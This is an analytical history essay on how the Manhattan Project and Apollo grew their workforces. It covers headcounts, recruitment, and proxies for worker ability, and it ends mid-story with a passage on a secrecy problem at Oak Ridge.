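# Talent Quality in the Manhattan Project and Apollo Workforce Ramp-Ups

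## How fast the two programs grew, and what talent quality means

The Manhattan Project was the U.S. government's program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Physicists had studied uranium fission in university laboratories for several years before the Army Corps of Engineers took over in August 1942 and turned the research into an industrial program. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium; reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium; and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. The scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts the cost at about $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of what the country spent on the war.

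Project Apollo was the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) program that landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. President Kennedy set the goal in 1961, to be met by the end of the decade, and James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, fought for the money. According to the history *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, NASA's annual budget rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, when it made up 5.3 percent of the federal budget. NASA spent nearly $20 billion on Apollo between 1959 and 1973.

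Both programs reached their goals after a ramp-up, in which the workforce grew several-fold within a few years. A program that starts with the best people it can find will eventually hire less able people if it keeps growing. Its success does not show how much weaker the later hires were or how much effort it took to work around them. Concerns about worker quality now also arise for research done by AI models, where a laboratory can add workers by running more copies of one model, each as able as the first.

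### Headcounts

The Manhattan District, the Army engineering command that ran the Manhattan Project, compiled a history of its personnel work in 1946, which was secret at the time. Wellerstein took his monthly employment figures from that history. They cover the employees of contractors, the companies and universities that did the government's work. They leave out soldiers, for whom the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) gives an estimate.

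| Group | Headcount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, all contractor employees | 125,310 at the peak in mid-1944 | Wellerstein |
| Manhattan Project, construction | about 90,000 at the peak in April 1944 | Manhattan District |
| Manhattan Project, plant operation and research | 68,928 in May 1945 | Manhattan District |
| Manhattan Project, soldiers | about 5,600 in 1945 | National Academies |
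| NASA civil servants | 10,000 in 1960; 36,000 in 1966 | *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* |
| NASA contractor employees | 36,500 in 1960; 376,700 in 1965 | *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* |

The bomb was still mostly theory in late 1942, so the Manhattan Project recruited nearly all of its workers, most of them in construction, within about 22 months. Construction employment peaked first and then fell quickly, to 46,726 by the end of 1944, while the plants and laboratories kept adding staff into the spring of 1945. The two peaks add up to almost 159,000, but the project never employed that many people at once.

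Scientists were a small part of the workforce. The district counted research staff together with plant operators, so its totals contain no figure for scientists alone, but Los Alamos is barely visible on Wellerstein's graph of employment. It had at most a couple of thousand contractor employees, in a project about sixty times as large.

Most readers will know the total in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which gives approximately 130,000 people at the peak and compares the labor force with that of the American automobile industry. That is a fair description of the workforce in mid-1944 but a poor measure of how many people the project had to find. By the end of 1946, its contractors had made roughly 610,000 hires, and more than 560,000 workers had left. Some left because their part of the construction was finished. Others quit or lost their jobs while work continued (at Hanford,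 about a fifth of the construction force left in an average month).

Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project up to August 1945. The estimate is rough because he assumed that contractors replaced some 17 percent of their workers every month, a rate he chose because it came closest to reproducing the known total. It may also count some people twice, since a worwho quit and came back was a new hire. Even so, recruiters made nearly four hires for every job that existed at the peak. That ratio matters more for the question of quality than the famous total does, because it indicates how far into the labor market recruiters had to go.

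NASA took longer to grow and ended up larger. Its own staff grew about three and a half times in six years. *Personnel Growth* reports that the spacecraft center went from 45 people in October 1958 to 3,345 in June 1963. Contractor employment grew tenfold in five years. The number of contractor employees per civil servant rose from fewer than four in 1960 to about ten by the middle of the decade, so each NASA employee had far more outside work to specify and check.

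Together the two groups make up the 400,000 people whom popular accounts credit with Apollo, and that total should be read with the same care. The civil servants worked for the whole agency, which spent only about half its budget directly on human spaceflight. Webb also deliberately stretched the definition of Apollo to count robotic probes such as Ranger and Surveyor as support for the landing. The contractor figure includes technicians and other staff as well as researchers. It also covers only one date, so more people must have worked on the program over its lifetime.

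### Talent quality and the marginal recruit

Talent quality means how well a worker can do the work that the program needs done. Ability is tied to a particular job because someone can be good at one and bad at another, as a fine theoretical physicist may be useless as an electrician. This matters for the Manhattan Project because its jobs varied so much. The Manhattan District said its recruits ranged "from common laborers to Nobel Prize winners". The marginal recruit is the next person a program hires, who may be less able than the average worker already there.

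Wartime managers recognized the problem. The district let contractors pay enough to avoid "a poor quality of worker", absenteeism and shortages. Its officers also held that the easier way to get a competent worker was to keep one who already had the job. They said this while defending a system of interviews meant to talk people out of quitting, but the remark implies that they expected a replacement to be worse, or at least harder to find.

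Average ability falls as a program grows, but output need not fall with it. In an invented example, six engineers apply, and a perfect test of the work scores them 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. A program that hires the top two has an average score of 9.5. If it hires all six, the average drops to 7.5, and the last recruit scores 5. Suppose only engineers scoring 9 or more can do the design work correctly, but all six can do the drafting. A team of two must split its time evenly between design and drafting, so it finishes one person-week of design each week. In a team of six, the top two can design full time while the other four draft, which doubles design output even though average ability is two points lower.

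That result depends on who gets which task. If a manager assigns design to the engineer who scored 5 and drafting to one of the best two, the program is back to one sound person-week of design, plus a week of faulty design that somebody has to find and redo. Supervision also reduces the gain. If each of the four newcomers takes up a quarter of a senior engineer's week, the two seniors lose a full person-week between them, and the team of six designs no more than the team of two did.

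Real hiring differs from the example in ways that mostly make the decline smaller. No test of ability is perfect, and a program that ranks applicants badly picks its early recruits partly by luck, so the later ones may not be much worse. A program can also widen its pool instead of going further down the same list. When Oak Ridge ran short of laborers in 1943, the War Manpower Commission, the agency that controlled civilian labor, arranged for job applicants in six southern states to see the project's interviewer before any other employer could make an offer. The Manhattan District reports that recruiters moved on to neighboring areas when those states could not supply enough men. The order of hiring also doesn't always follow ability. An excellent chemist whose company would not let him go in 1942 might arrive in 1944, after many weaker people.

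### Where the scientists and engineers came from

A program can fill a technical job by moving a trained person from other work or by training a new one. Moving someone takes weeks or months, but the previous employer loses that person and the national supply of trained people stays the same. Training a new engineer adds to the supply, but a degree takes about four years and a doctorate several more.

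The Manhattan Project had no time to train scientists from scratch, and it recruited in a country with almost no spare labor. Unemployment had fallen from about 9 million in July 1940 to 780,000 in September 1943. From 1940, two federal bodies compiled the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel to match scientists with war work. According to the National Academies, the roster's office had certified 136,593 names by late November 1942 in response to 1,590 requests from agencies, industry and agriculture, and the roster held about 400,000 names by January 1946. Few of the people placed through it seem to have worked on the bomb, but its office did supply names, education and work histories when the Army went looking for technically trained soldiers.

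The project found most of its senior people in other ways. It brought in scientists through research contracts with their universities, and it used its contractors' existing staffs. The chemical company DuPont moved many of its best technical people from its other branches to Hanford and Oak Ridge, and the Tennessee Eastman Corporation drew staff from its Kingsport plant and the Eastman Kodak plants in Rochester. Samuel Arnold, an academic recruiter, toured colleges and universities. When a company refused to release someone, the Manhattan District could insist that he would contribute more to the war on its project than in his current job, and the War Manpower Commission would then declare him available over the company's objection. Skilled tradesmen were also scarce. At one point the project needed 2,500 more electricians than it could find through ordinary recruiting, so it borrowed them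 from other employers for ninety days.

These powers affect how one should judge the quality of the project's talent. A program with first claim on the nation's scientists can grow quickly without its own standards falling much, because other laboratories and factories have to manage with whoever is left. The loss of quality then shows up in their records, which a historian of the bomb has no reason to consult.

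Apollo had eight years, enough time for students to train as engineers and join the program. A student who began an engineering degree in the autumn of 1961 could graduate in 1965, when NASA's contractors employed more than 370,000 people. The GI Bill had also been paying for veterans to attend college, including for technical degrees, since the 1940s. NASA's history of its Apollo-era engineers describes Hank Smith, who trained as a Navy fighter pilot, finished college at the University of Florida on the GI Bill after the Korean War and became a facilities design engineer at Kennedy Space Center. His case doesn't show how many others took this route into the agency.

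Mostly, though, NASA contracted for the work of people who already had jobs elsewhere. Between 80 and 90 percent of its budget in the 1960s went to contracts, and *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* calls this almost the only way to tap the talent already in the aerospace industry and the leading research universities. Companies that had built military aircraft and missiles had engineering departments, test stands and experienced supervisors, so a contract gave NASA a working organization as well as the people in it. Webb gave another reason in his foreword to *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982). He and his deputies wanted to put their hardest problems before "the largest possible number of able minds" because they could not know in advance who would solve them.

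The supply they drew on was larger than in 1942 but still tight. In the early 1950s the placement bureau of the American Institute of Physics reported that listed jobs had risen 420 percent within a year, while the number of physicists looking for work had fallen 16 percent. The government kept a National Register of scientists through these years, originally as a pool of skilled people for emergencies. *Some results of the 1962 physics roster* (Barisch, 1964) reports that by 1964 the register's value as a source of statistics had become more important than that original purpose.

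Pay is further evidence that trained people were scarce. Wartime controls held most wages down, yet the Manhattan District judged that the staff of its research contractors, mostly universities, probably got the largest raises of anyone on the project. Scientists often asked for more than the district thought justified, and the district paid because it could not succeed without them. Scarcity does not explain the whole increase, since part of it made up for lost academic privileges and part brought professors level with colleagues in industry.

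The economist Austan Goolsbee found the same pressure in data from later decades. For *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), he compared federal research spending with scientists' wages in a national household survey. Wages rose when spending rose, especially in fields close to defense such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee argues that most research money goes to salaries and the number of researchers responds slowly, so part of any increase pays the same people more for the same work. If so, a program that doubles its research budget gets less than twice the research. He calculated that estimates which ignore this effect may overstate the effectiveness of research funding by 30 to 50 percent. But rising pay does not prove that recruits were getting worse, because a rich program can use higher pay to attract better people than it had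 before, again taking them from other employers.

### What the records can show about quality

Direct measurements of individual ability are rare in both programs, so any claim about the quality of their people relies on a proxy, which is something countable that should vary with ability. The surviving records contain several such proxies.

- Credentials, meaning degrees, past employers and years of experience, are the easiest to find, and they show what a recruiter knew on the day of hiring. They are weakest where the work is new. Nobody in 1942 had experience of making plutonium in quantity, since chemists had first isolated the element only the year before.

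- Reputation picks up things that a degree misses. Webb recalled in the foreword to Levine that NASA delegated authority to managers "whom we had tested by experience or knew from past associations". It works for core staff, the experienced people who join early. It says little about strangers, and most of the people hired late in a ramp-up are strangers to those hiring them.

- Pay shows what an employer would give to get someone. It reflects scarcity and bargaining as much as skill.

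- Dismissals look like the most direct evidence, and they are easy to misread. Among construction workers at Hanford, resignations outnumbered dismissals three to one, and only about a quarter of the dismissals were for unsatisfactory work; the rest were for chronic absenteeism. By Wellerstein's figures, then, roughly one departure in sixteen was a firing for poor work. That is better read as a minimum than as the share of poor workers, because a foreman who is short of men will put up with a weak one, and weak workers also quit. The denominator matters too. Dismissals were a larger share of departures in Oak Ridge's plants (a little over 40 percent) than among Hanford's builders (25 percent), yet so many fewer people left the plants that a worker's chance of dismissal in a given month was lower there, about 3 percent against 5.

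- Defects, such as bad welds or errors in a program, are closest to the work itself. Their number depends on how hard inspectors look. A fall in defects can come from better workers, but also from simpler tasks or a checking step that catches mistakes before anyone counts them.

- Schedule and output measure what the program cared about most. Levine tabulated NASA's schedule slippage by type of project and by center, which at least allows comparison within one agency. Late money, design changes and unexpected physics also delay projects, and a capable team with a hard task can finish behind a mediocre team with an easy one. Output has the further complication that people improve. When the Manhattan District explained how its plants could cut staff sharply after the war, it listed the growing skill of individual workers among the reasons, so a judgment made on the day those workers were hired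 would have rated them too low.

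## Los Alamos: recruiting scientists by reputation

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Berkeley theoretical physicist who directed Los Alamos, built the laboratory around people whose work he already knew. David Hawkins completed the main early account, the Manhattan District's history of the laboratory, in 1946. Hawkins had been an administrator there and handled its draft deferments, so he knew the personnel records well and had some interest in defending them. He also left out personalities on principle. His history is therefore a good guide to where the scientists came from and how the laboratory used them, but a poor one to their individual ability, and claims about their quality rest mainly on reputation.

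### The first scientists

Selection began before the laboratory existed. In June 1942 Oppenheimer took charge of research on fast neutrons, the particles that would carry a bomb's chain reaction, and met eight other physicists in Berkeley to go through the theory of the weapon. At least six of the eight later worked at Los Alamos. Meanwhile, teams at nine universities and research institutions were measuring nuclear properties under contract. By the time the Army had a site, in November, Oppenheimer had seen months of work from many of the people he would want to hire, which is better evidence than a degree or a letter of recommendation.

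These teams became the core of the staff, and some moved as a unit. Hawkins lists groups from seven universities (Berkeley, Chicago, Minnesota, Princeton, Purdue, Stanford and Wisconsin) and individuals from eleven other institutions. The Wisconsin group brought two particle accelerators. The Princeton group went to Harvard, learned to run the cyclotron there, took it apart and shipped it to New Mexico. Hiring whole groups saved months of setting up. It also spared Oppenheimer from judging every junior member, though it meant relying on the group leaders' judgment.

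Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 traveling the country recruiting scientists, according to Atomic Archive's *Recruiting the Staff*. Many of the people he wanted already had war jobs. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, used his position as chairman of the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that organized weapons research, to help get them released. In February, Conant and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave Oppenheimer a letter to show candidates. It described the product only as an "instrument of war" with a code name. It promised that the laboratory would be civilian at first, but said that the scientific staff would later consist of Army officers, starting in 1944 at the earliest. Robert Bacher, a physicist working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined but promised to resign as soon as that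 happened. The Army later dropped the plan.

Only scientists could learn anything about the work before they accepted. Technicians and administrators had to take a job in an unknown place for an unknown purpose, according to Atomic Archive's *Living at Los Alamos*. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Staff Badge Photos* says most candidates were doing important war work and needed a compelling reason to leave it. Recruiters could give physicists that reason by describing the project, but they could not do this for machinists. The physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 account, in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter XII. The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, praises a "galaxy of scientific stars" but says junior scientists and technicians were harder to get.

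Secrecy also kept the laboratory's own staff from making recruiting trips to universities, so hiring by reputation was partly a necessity. It worked for senior scientists because Los Alamos needed few of them and its members usually knew them. But the laboratory needed many young scientists, and most had not had time to establish a reputation. From November 1943 it relied on outside recruiters, including an official of the National Roster who visited campuses on its behalf, to find scientists its members did not know.

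Groves appointed an outside committee of five under W. K. Lewis of MIT, which reported favorably in May 1943 on the competence of the early scientific staff and on the jobs they had been given. This is as close as the early record comes to an independent evaluation, but the reviewers had ties to the people they reviewed. One had attended the Berkeley meeting the summer before, and another was Conant's vice chairman. Their report is better read as an endorsement by well-informed colleagues than as an independent test.

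### Growth and later arrivals

Planners originally expected about 30 scientists, but by early 1943 the figure was about 100, with a somewhat larger total staff. The workforce then doubled roughly every nine months and reached 2,231 in May 1945, of whom 1,109 were civilians and nearly all the rest were soldiers with technical duties. The number of scientists rose every month until almost the end of the war, but they made up a shrinking share of new employees.

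The average age of Los Alamos scientists in May 1945 was 29.4, the most common age was 27, and only one was over 58. Recruitment by reputation therefore describes how the laboratory found its leaders better than how it found a typical scientist, who could have been only a few years out of university.

The British mission, which began to arrive in December 1943, brought experience that the Americans lacked. Its resident scientists included seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists, five explosives specialists and two electronics experts. Los Alamos had hired mostly nuclear physicists, and few of them knew much about hydrodynamics, the study of moving fluids, which also describes how metal behaves under the pressure of an explosion. Hawkins thought their early work on it too formal and mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British consultant, supplied much of the missing physical understanding.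 For example, he showed that the boundary between two materials is unstable when the lighter one pushes the heavier one, a principle that affected the bomb's design. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came as a consultant at about the same time, revived research on the fission process itself, which the staff had neglected under the pressure of daily problems. Excellent people from one field can easily share the same gap in knowledge, and hiring more people like them would not have filled it.

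Scientific reputation also did not indicate loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, one of the British theorists, had been passing nuclear information to the Soviet Union since 1942 and continued at Los Alamos.

According to Atomic Archive's *Taking Care of Business*, Conant sent Los Alamos as many scientists as Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare in the fall of 1944. Bacher and two colleagues toured the other sites to find them. The late recruits included two of the most distinguished people on the site. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor, arrived in September, and Samuel Allison followed in November. Each had been directing a laboratory in the Chicago area, according to the American Institute of Physics reference page *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*.

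### Divisions, lectures and the colloquium

By the summer of 1944 Los Alamos had 34 groups in four divisions, which covered theoretical physics, experimental physics, ordnance and engineering, and chemistry and metallurgy. Group leaders answered to division leaders, who answered to Oppenheimer and sat with him on a Governing Board that connected the divisions' work. When physicists produced a new nuclear measurement, for instance, the board used it to set specifications for the ordnance engineers, whose designs determined what the metallurgists had to make. This arrangement let a few senior people decide what mattered while newer staff worked on problems of manageable size. The board used senior time less well in its first eight months, when it spent perhaps two-thirds of its meetings on matters such as housing, transport, and who should have a pickup truck.

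Even the eminent scientists among the first staff needed teaching. In April 1943 Robert Serber, a theorist from Oppenheimer's Berkeley group, gave a short course of lectures, later known as the *Los Alamos Primer*, on what physicists then knew about the bomb. He began with the energy released by fission. A gram of uranium-235 releases about 7 × 10¹⁷ ergs, about 17 million times the 4 × 10¹⁰ ergs from a gram of TNT, so a kilogram of uranium could in principle match roughly 17,000 tons of TNT.

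Serber went on to critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction sustains itself. A bomb has to bring smaller pieces together quickly to form more than a critical mass, because if a stray neutron starts the reaction while the pieces are still closing, the material expands and the reaction stops after releasing little of its energy. Serber estimated critical masses of 15 kilograms for uranium-235 and 5 kilograms for plutonium, each inside a shell of ordinary uranium. Both figures proved reasonably accurate. Hawkins called this partly luck, since many of the inputs were rough guesses, but also took it as a sign of how advanced the theory was. The scientists spent the second half of April turning the theory into a research program.

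After that, a weekly colloquium kept people informed. Anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend, and those who went regularly got a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems. This departed sharply from compartmentalization, the Army's usual practice of telling workers only what their jobs required. Many of the scientists had experienced compartmentalization in other war research and strongly opposed it. The Army accepted free discussion inside the fence in exchange for tight control outside it, including an isolated site and travel restrictions. Speakers sometimes left out figures of military value. Hawkins conceded that the colloquium was hard to justify on narrow technical grounds, and defended it mainly for the sense of common responsibility it gave the staff.

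### The reorganization of August 1944

Los Alamos had two main ways to assemble a critical mass. In the gun method, a cannon fires one piece of fissile material into another. In implosion, explosives around a ball of the material squeeze it from all sides. The laboratory at first organized its work around the gun method because artillery was familiar. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist from the Bureau of Standards, was almost alone in thinking implosion was the better method, and the leadership supported his work as a backup.

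In the summer of 1944 one of the physics groups measured how often plutonium made in a reactor undergoes fission on its own. The rate was so high that a stray neutron would set off the plutonium before the gun design could bring the pieces together. The gun could still be used for uranium, but unless implosion worked, the plutonium from Hanford would be useless.

Oppenheimer responded by creating two divisions for the problem. Bacher, who had led experimental physics, took charge of Weapon Physics, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky took charge of Explosives. According to AIP's lists, seven of the ten groups in Bacher's new division had leaders who had already run a group elsewhere in the laboratory. Edwin McMillan had been a deputy leader of the ordnance division, in charge of the gun program. Charles Critchfield had led the group designing the gun's projectile and target, and Bruno Rossi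 had been in charge of detectors. Oppenheimer could choose them based on a year or more of observed work at Los Alamos, which was much firmer evidence than the reputations on which he had hired them.

In June, Kistiakowsky replaced Neddermeyer as head of the experiments on implosion, which Neddermeyer had championed. After August, Neddermeyer led one of the measurement groups. The laboratory evidently judged the ability to manage a crash program separately from the ability to have the right idea early.

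The reorganization did not simply send all the best people to the hardest problem. Canceling the plutonium gun had left chemists and physicists without work, so some of the moves took no one away from other projects. Oppenheimer had also let Edward Teller, who led the theoretical group on implosion, leave to work on the hydrogen bomb, a distant second in priority. Rudolf Peierls of the British mission took over the implosion group in June 1944. Fermi's new division also dealt with questions outside the main project, though he advised across the laboratory. Even so, the shift to implosion was large. The divisions for weapon physics, explosives and ordnance, together with the machine shops, came to employ more than half of the staff, and the scientists successfully tested a plutonium bomb eleven months after the reorganization.

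### What the recruiting cost

The Manhattan District's personnel history records pay demands that the Army met despite thinking them excessive, but these came from scientists at the project's other research contractors. The history does not cover Los Alamos, where the complaint was that some scientists were paid too little. Young scientists there started on a government scale based on their degrees and how long ago they had earned them. Others kept their previous salaries, with an adjustment for professors whose universities had paid them for ten months a year. People from industry therefore earned more than academics, and a skilled technician without a degree could earn more than a young physicist.

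The laboratory proposed a system of raises in June 1943, but the Army did not approve one until February 1944, and it still froze most salaries above $400 a month. The officer who had to approve increases was based in Los Angeles and knew little about the work. As a result, pay at Los Alamos is a better guide to a person's previous employer than to his ability. Few scientists seem to have left over pay. They made up a very small share of the people who had quit by June 1945, while skilled workers such as machinists made up a large share.

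Keeping the scientists out of the draft took constant effort, because most were of military age and the laboratory could not tell draft boards what they did. In February 1944 the War Department stopped deferring men under 22 who worked for it or its contractors. Los Alamos had a small group of highly trained people that young, and the Army drafted them and then assigned them back to the laboratory as soldiers. Across the whole project, the Manhattan District took some pride in its restraint, citing a 1945 survey in which it led sixteen government agencies in supporting deferment only for deserving cases. The survey is evidence that the District followed the rules, but the deferred men were still unavailable to the armed forces.

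Los Alamos also took people from other war research. Bacher and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, both came from MIT's Radiation Laboratory, the center of American radar research. Nobody measured what radar research lost when they left. Later transfers probably disrupted other war research less. A rocket group at the California Institute of Technology, for example, had nearly finished its own research when it took on part of the bomb's engineering in late 1944.

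The laboratory's administration also suffered. Oppenheimer's first permanent personnel director was a physicist, and scientists filled many other management posts because few professional managers understood large-scale research. Hawkins judged that this made the laboratory more united but less efficient.

### How much elite selection explains

One reason to credit the scientists' quality is that nuclear material was scarce. Each full test would use up material that could have gone into a weapon, so the laboratory expected to run one or two at most. Engineers normally find their mistakes by building something and seeing how it fails, but at Los Alamos they had to test the parts separately and rely on theory to predict how the whole would behave. An error of judgment might not come to light until the bomb failed, and a larger number of competent people would not necessarily prevent it. The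 plutonium design worked at its first full test, and the Army used the uranium bomb without a nuclear test. The work also had no established experts. Hawkins believed that no existing group could have had much success at the ordnance work, and that those who did succeed came from several professions. The switch to implosion in 1944 is the best evidence for this view, since it required people who could do well at work they had not come to do.

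The scientists at Los Alamos could not make a bomb without uranium or plutonium, which large industrial plants had to produce. Los Alamos had its first combat bomb ready on August 2, 1945, within four days of receiving the last of the uranium for it. Accumulating material took most of the time between the July test and that date. Better designers could hardly have finished the bomb much sooner, though less capable designers could have missed the date.

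Los Alamos also had exceptional priority for supplies. By May 1945 its most urgent purchase requests could go to the highest authority in any government agency, and a special cargo plane could collect the goods from anywhere in the country. Even so, the company making the electrical firing units for the plutonium bomb fell behind, and it was the end of July before the laboratory had tested enough of them to be sure they were safe with high explosive. Engineering was a weak point from the start. AIP lists four chief engineers between September 1943 and August 1944, which suggests that physicists who were good at choosing other physicists had less success hiring outside their field. Hartley Rowe, the chief engineer of the United Fruit Company, arrived in November 1944 and helped move the work from laboratory models to production.

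Britain offers a rough comparison. In mid-1942 its theoretical analysis of the bomb was somewhat ahead of the American one, and several of the people responsible later worked at Los Alamos. But according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Britain lacked the resources for a full program while it was fighting for survival. The comparison is imperfect because many British physicists were busy with other war work, which left the country short of available talent as well as factories. Still, first-rate theorists were clearly not enough to build a bomb. Whether they were necessary is harder to tell, since nobody gave an ordinary group of physicists the same plants and priority.

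Recruiting scientists by reputation probably helped Los Alamos a good deal in recovering from the failure of the plutonium gun, but had much less effect on when the bombs were ready. The laboratory recruited only part of its workforce this way. By May 1945 about half of the people there were in uniform, and few of them had any scientific reputation when they arrived.

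## Los Alamos: technical soldiers and the division of hand computation

Most of the soldiers at Los Alamos belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment (SED), a unit the Army created for the Manhattan Project on May 22, 1943. As the draft rules tightened, the project could no longer find enough technically trained civilians. The detachment let the Army return drafted technicians to their old jobs, as it did with the youngest scientists at Los Alamos, and transfer in qualified men already serving elsewhere. The Manhattan District gave two reasons for keeping these men in uniform. Discharging them in wartime to take jobs on a secret project would have drawn attention and caused resentment, and the Army could control soldiers more tightly than civilians.

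The detachment began with 334 authorized places. By October 31, 1945, the Army had authorized 6,032 enlisted personnel across all sites, but the district's enlisted strength peaked at 4,976 the next day. That total included military police, service troops and women as well as technicians. The number of scientific and technical men the district had selected individually by the time of Hiroshima is a better measure of technical recruiting. The district's history gives this number as more than 3,600 in one place and 3,500 in another. Los Alamos had over 475 SED soldiers by the end of 1943, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021). It had 1,917 enlisted men of all kinds by November 1945.

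### How the Army chose the soldiers

Recruiters chose these men from records and interviews. Besides the National Roster, they used lists of graduating students from universities and engineering colleges, which included each man's draft status. The Army Specialized Training Program, which sent soldiers to college for technical courses, let the district interview its students. Other interviewers toured Army camps, and manufacturers gave information about former employees in the forces.

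In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave long after the war, the physicist Richard Feynman remembered the soldiers he supervised as "clever boys from high school who had engineering ability". That understates their education, since about 29 percent of the detachment had college degrees. Some went directly into research. According to the Nuclear Museum, Donald Ames graduated in chemistry in December 1943, joined Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of Chicago as a soldier, and made the first measurements of the visible spectra of several forms of plutonium.

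*The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports that the detachment averaged 133 on the Army General Classification Test, the highest score of any unit in the Army. The Army had scaled the test to an average of 100 and used it to measure general aptitude, so a high score was little evidence that a man could already do a particular job. The district expected to train a large share of its recruits anyway, because so much of the work was new.

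### Splitting a calculation among people

The theorists had to predict how a bomb would behave, but nobody could solve the equations exactly, and approximate answers took an enormous amount of arithmetic. In the spring of 1943 Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, two young physicists from Berkeley, set up a group to do the arithmetic on desk calculators about the size of typewriters. People who did this work were called computers.

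The group began with about a dozen volunteers, many of them wives of the scientific staff. Groves encouraged families to work because they needed no extra housing or security clearance. Several of the women had degrees in mathematics or science, and the chemist Joseph Hirschfelder taught a course for those with less training. The group eventually had 25 members, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps, and was the largest in the theoretical division.

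Mary Frankel, the group's first supervisor, turned each problem into written instructions. Archer illustrates this with a very simple calculation, finding the value halfway between two entries in a table:

c = (a + b)/2

To average two numbers, *a* and *b*, Frankel's sheet would have a row for each, with a note of where to find the number and a space for its value, followed by a row for the sum and a row for half the sum. Anyone who could work the calculator could fill in the sheet without knowing what the numbers described. Frankel also specified how many decimal places to keep, since too few would make the answer inaccurate and too many would waste time. Five or six people worked on different parts of a problem during a four-hour shift. They did the more important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked the results along the way.

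In March 1944 the laboratory divided the work further. It had ordered punched-card machines from IBM, and Frankel, Nelson and Feynman wanted to test the procedure for an implosion calculation before the machines arrived. They gave each woman a single operation, such as adding or multiplying, and she wrote her result on an index card and passed it to the next woman. Feynman recalled that this was much faster than having each person do every step, and that it matched the speed predicted for the machines. After the machines came, he arranged a contest between them and the people doing hand computation. The two sides were nearly level for two days, until the people got tired.

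### Punched cards and error checking

The punched-card machines arrived on April 4, 1944. The mathematician Naomi Livesay was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training in using them. She developed the first implosion program with Frankel and Nelson, designed the wiring that told each machine what to do, and trained and supervised about 20 operators, most of them SED soldiers. None of the operators had used such machines before, but they started the first implosion problem within about a week and were soon working around the clock, six days a week.

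A deck of cards described the implosion at one instant, with a card for each point in the material. The operators ran the deck through about a dozen machines, which did the arithmetic and punched a new deck describing the implosion a moment later. They then repeated the process with the new deck. Los Alamos Science (1983) reports that each machine took 1 to 5 seconds per card, so a deck of 50 cards would need 10 to 50 minutes of machine time for each step forward in time, not counting the time to carry cards and change the wiring. Even the halfway value in Archer's example took 11 steps on three machines. The standard multiplier could not divide, so the operators' instructions replaced division by 2 with multiplication by 0.5.

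Some of the work was too complicated for the machines. When the shock wave in the simulation reached a boundary between two materials, the operators passed the calculation to the hand-computing group and took it back once the wave was inside a single material again.

Errors came from both people and machines. Operators could catch typing mistakes by retyping a card on a machine that compared the two versions. Dust could make the machines' electrical switches stick, so the theorists chose a numerical method that tolerated small errors. Operators ignored mistakes in the last digits, corrected larger ones, and ran some steps several times.

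The soldiers later found a quicker way to repair a large error. Each new number depended on its neighbors in the previous deck, so a mistake on one card spread to a few more cards at every step. The operators had previously repeated the work with the whole deck. Feynman describes how they instead recalculated only about ten cards around the mistake while the full deck of 50 kept going. The small deck took roughly a fifth of the time per step, so it could catch up and replace the bad cards.

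### Feynman's account of the soldiers' output

Feynman took over supervision of the machine calculations from Frankel in January 1945. By Feynman's account, Frankel had become so absorbed in experimenting with the machines that he neglected the staff, and the group had finished only three problems in nine months. Feynman thought the main trouble was that nobody had told the soldiers operating the machines what the numbers were for. Los Alamos allowed its scientists to discuss their work freely but had not extended this freedom to the soldiers. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for Feynman to give the soldiers a lecture on the project.

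Feynman called the result a "complete transformation". The soldiers worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs. They finished nine problems in the next three months, which he described as "nearly ten times as fast". By his figures, the rate rose ninefold, from one problem every three months to three a month.

Other records support the later rate but not the earlier one. Lewis counts eight implosion problems finished by the end of 1944, less than nine months after the machines arrived. Archer counts 12 between April and July 1945, or three a month. By these counts, output rose a little more than threefold. Feynman's talk is also slightly inconsistent, since in it a colleague says near the end of the war that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month.

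The lecture was also only one of several changes. Feynman credits a new way of running the machines. A single deck left most of them idle, so the group began sending two or three problems around at once, with cards of a different color for each. Archer considers this a major part of the improvement. The method raised the number of problems finished each month but didn't make any one problem faster, so when the theorists wanted a prediction for the actual test bomb within about a month, the group had to put everything else aside.

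Archer thinks the lecture probably took place in April 1945, after a month in which the group finished nothing. By then the operators had up to a year of practice, and a test was coming in July. Since November 1944 they had also had better multipliers, two of which could divide. The new multipliers cannot explain a jump that began five months later, but they make 1944 a poor baseline.

The lecture may still have mattered a great deal. Lewis says the soldiers came up with the colored decks after learning about the project. But they could have noticed idle machines without knowing about the bomb, and a more attentive supervisor might have got the same suggestion without the lecture. The hand-computing group never received a similar briefing, and its jobs varied too much for a simple comparison of output. Feynman's story is good evidence that informed soldiers contributed ideas, but weak evidence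 for how much the information alone increased output.

### Secrecy and safety at Oak Ridge

In another of Feynman's stories, the harm done by secrecy is easier to trace. Los Alamos had sent Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in a sample, but the staff there kept getting it wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, over the Army's objections. He saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

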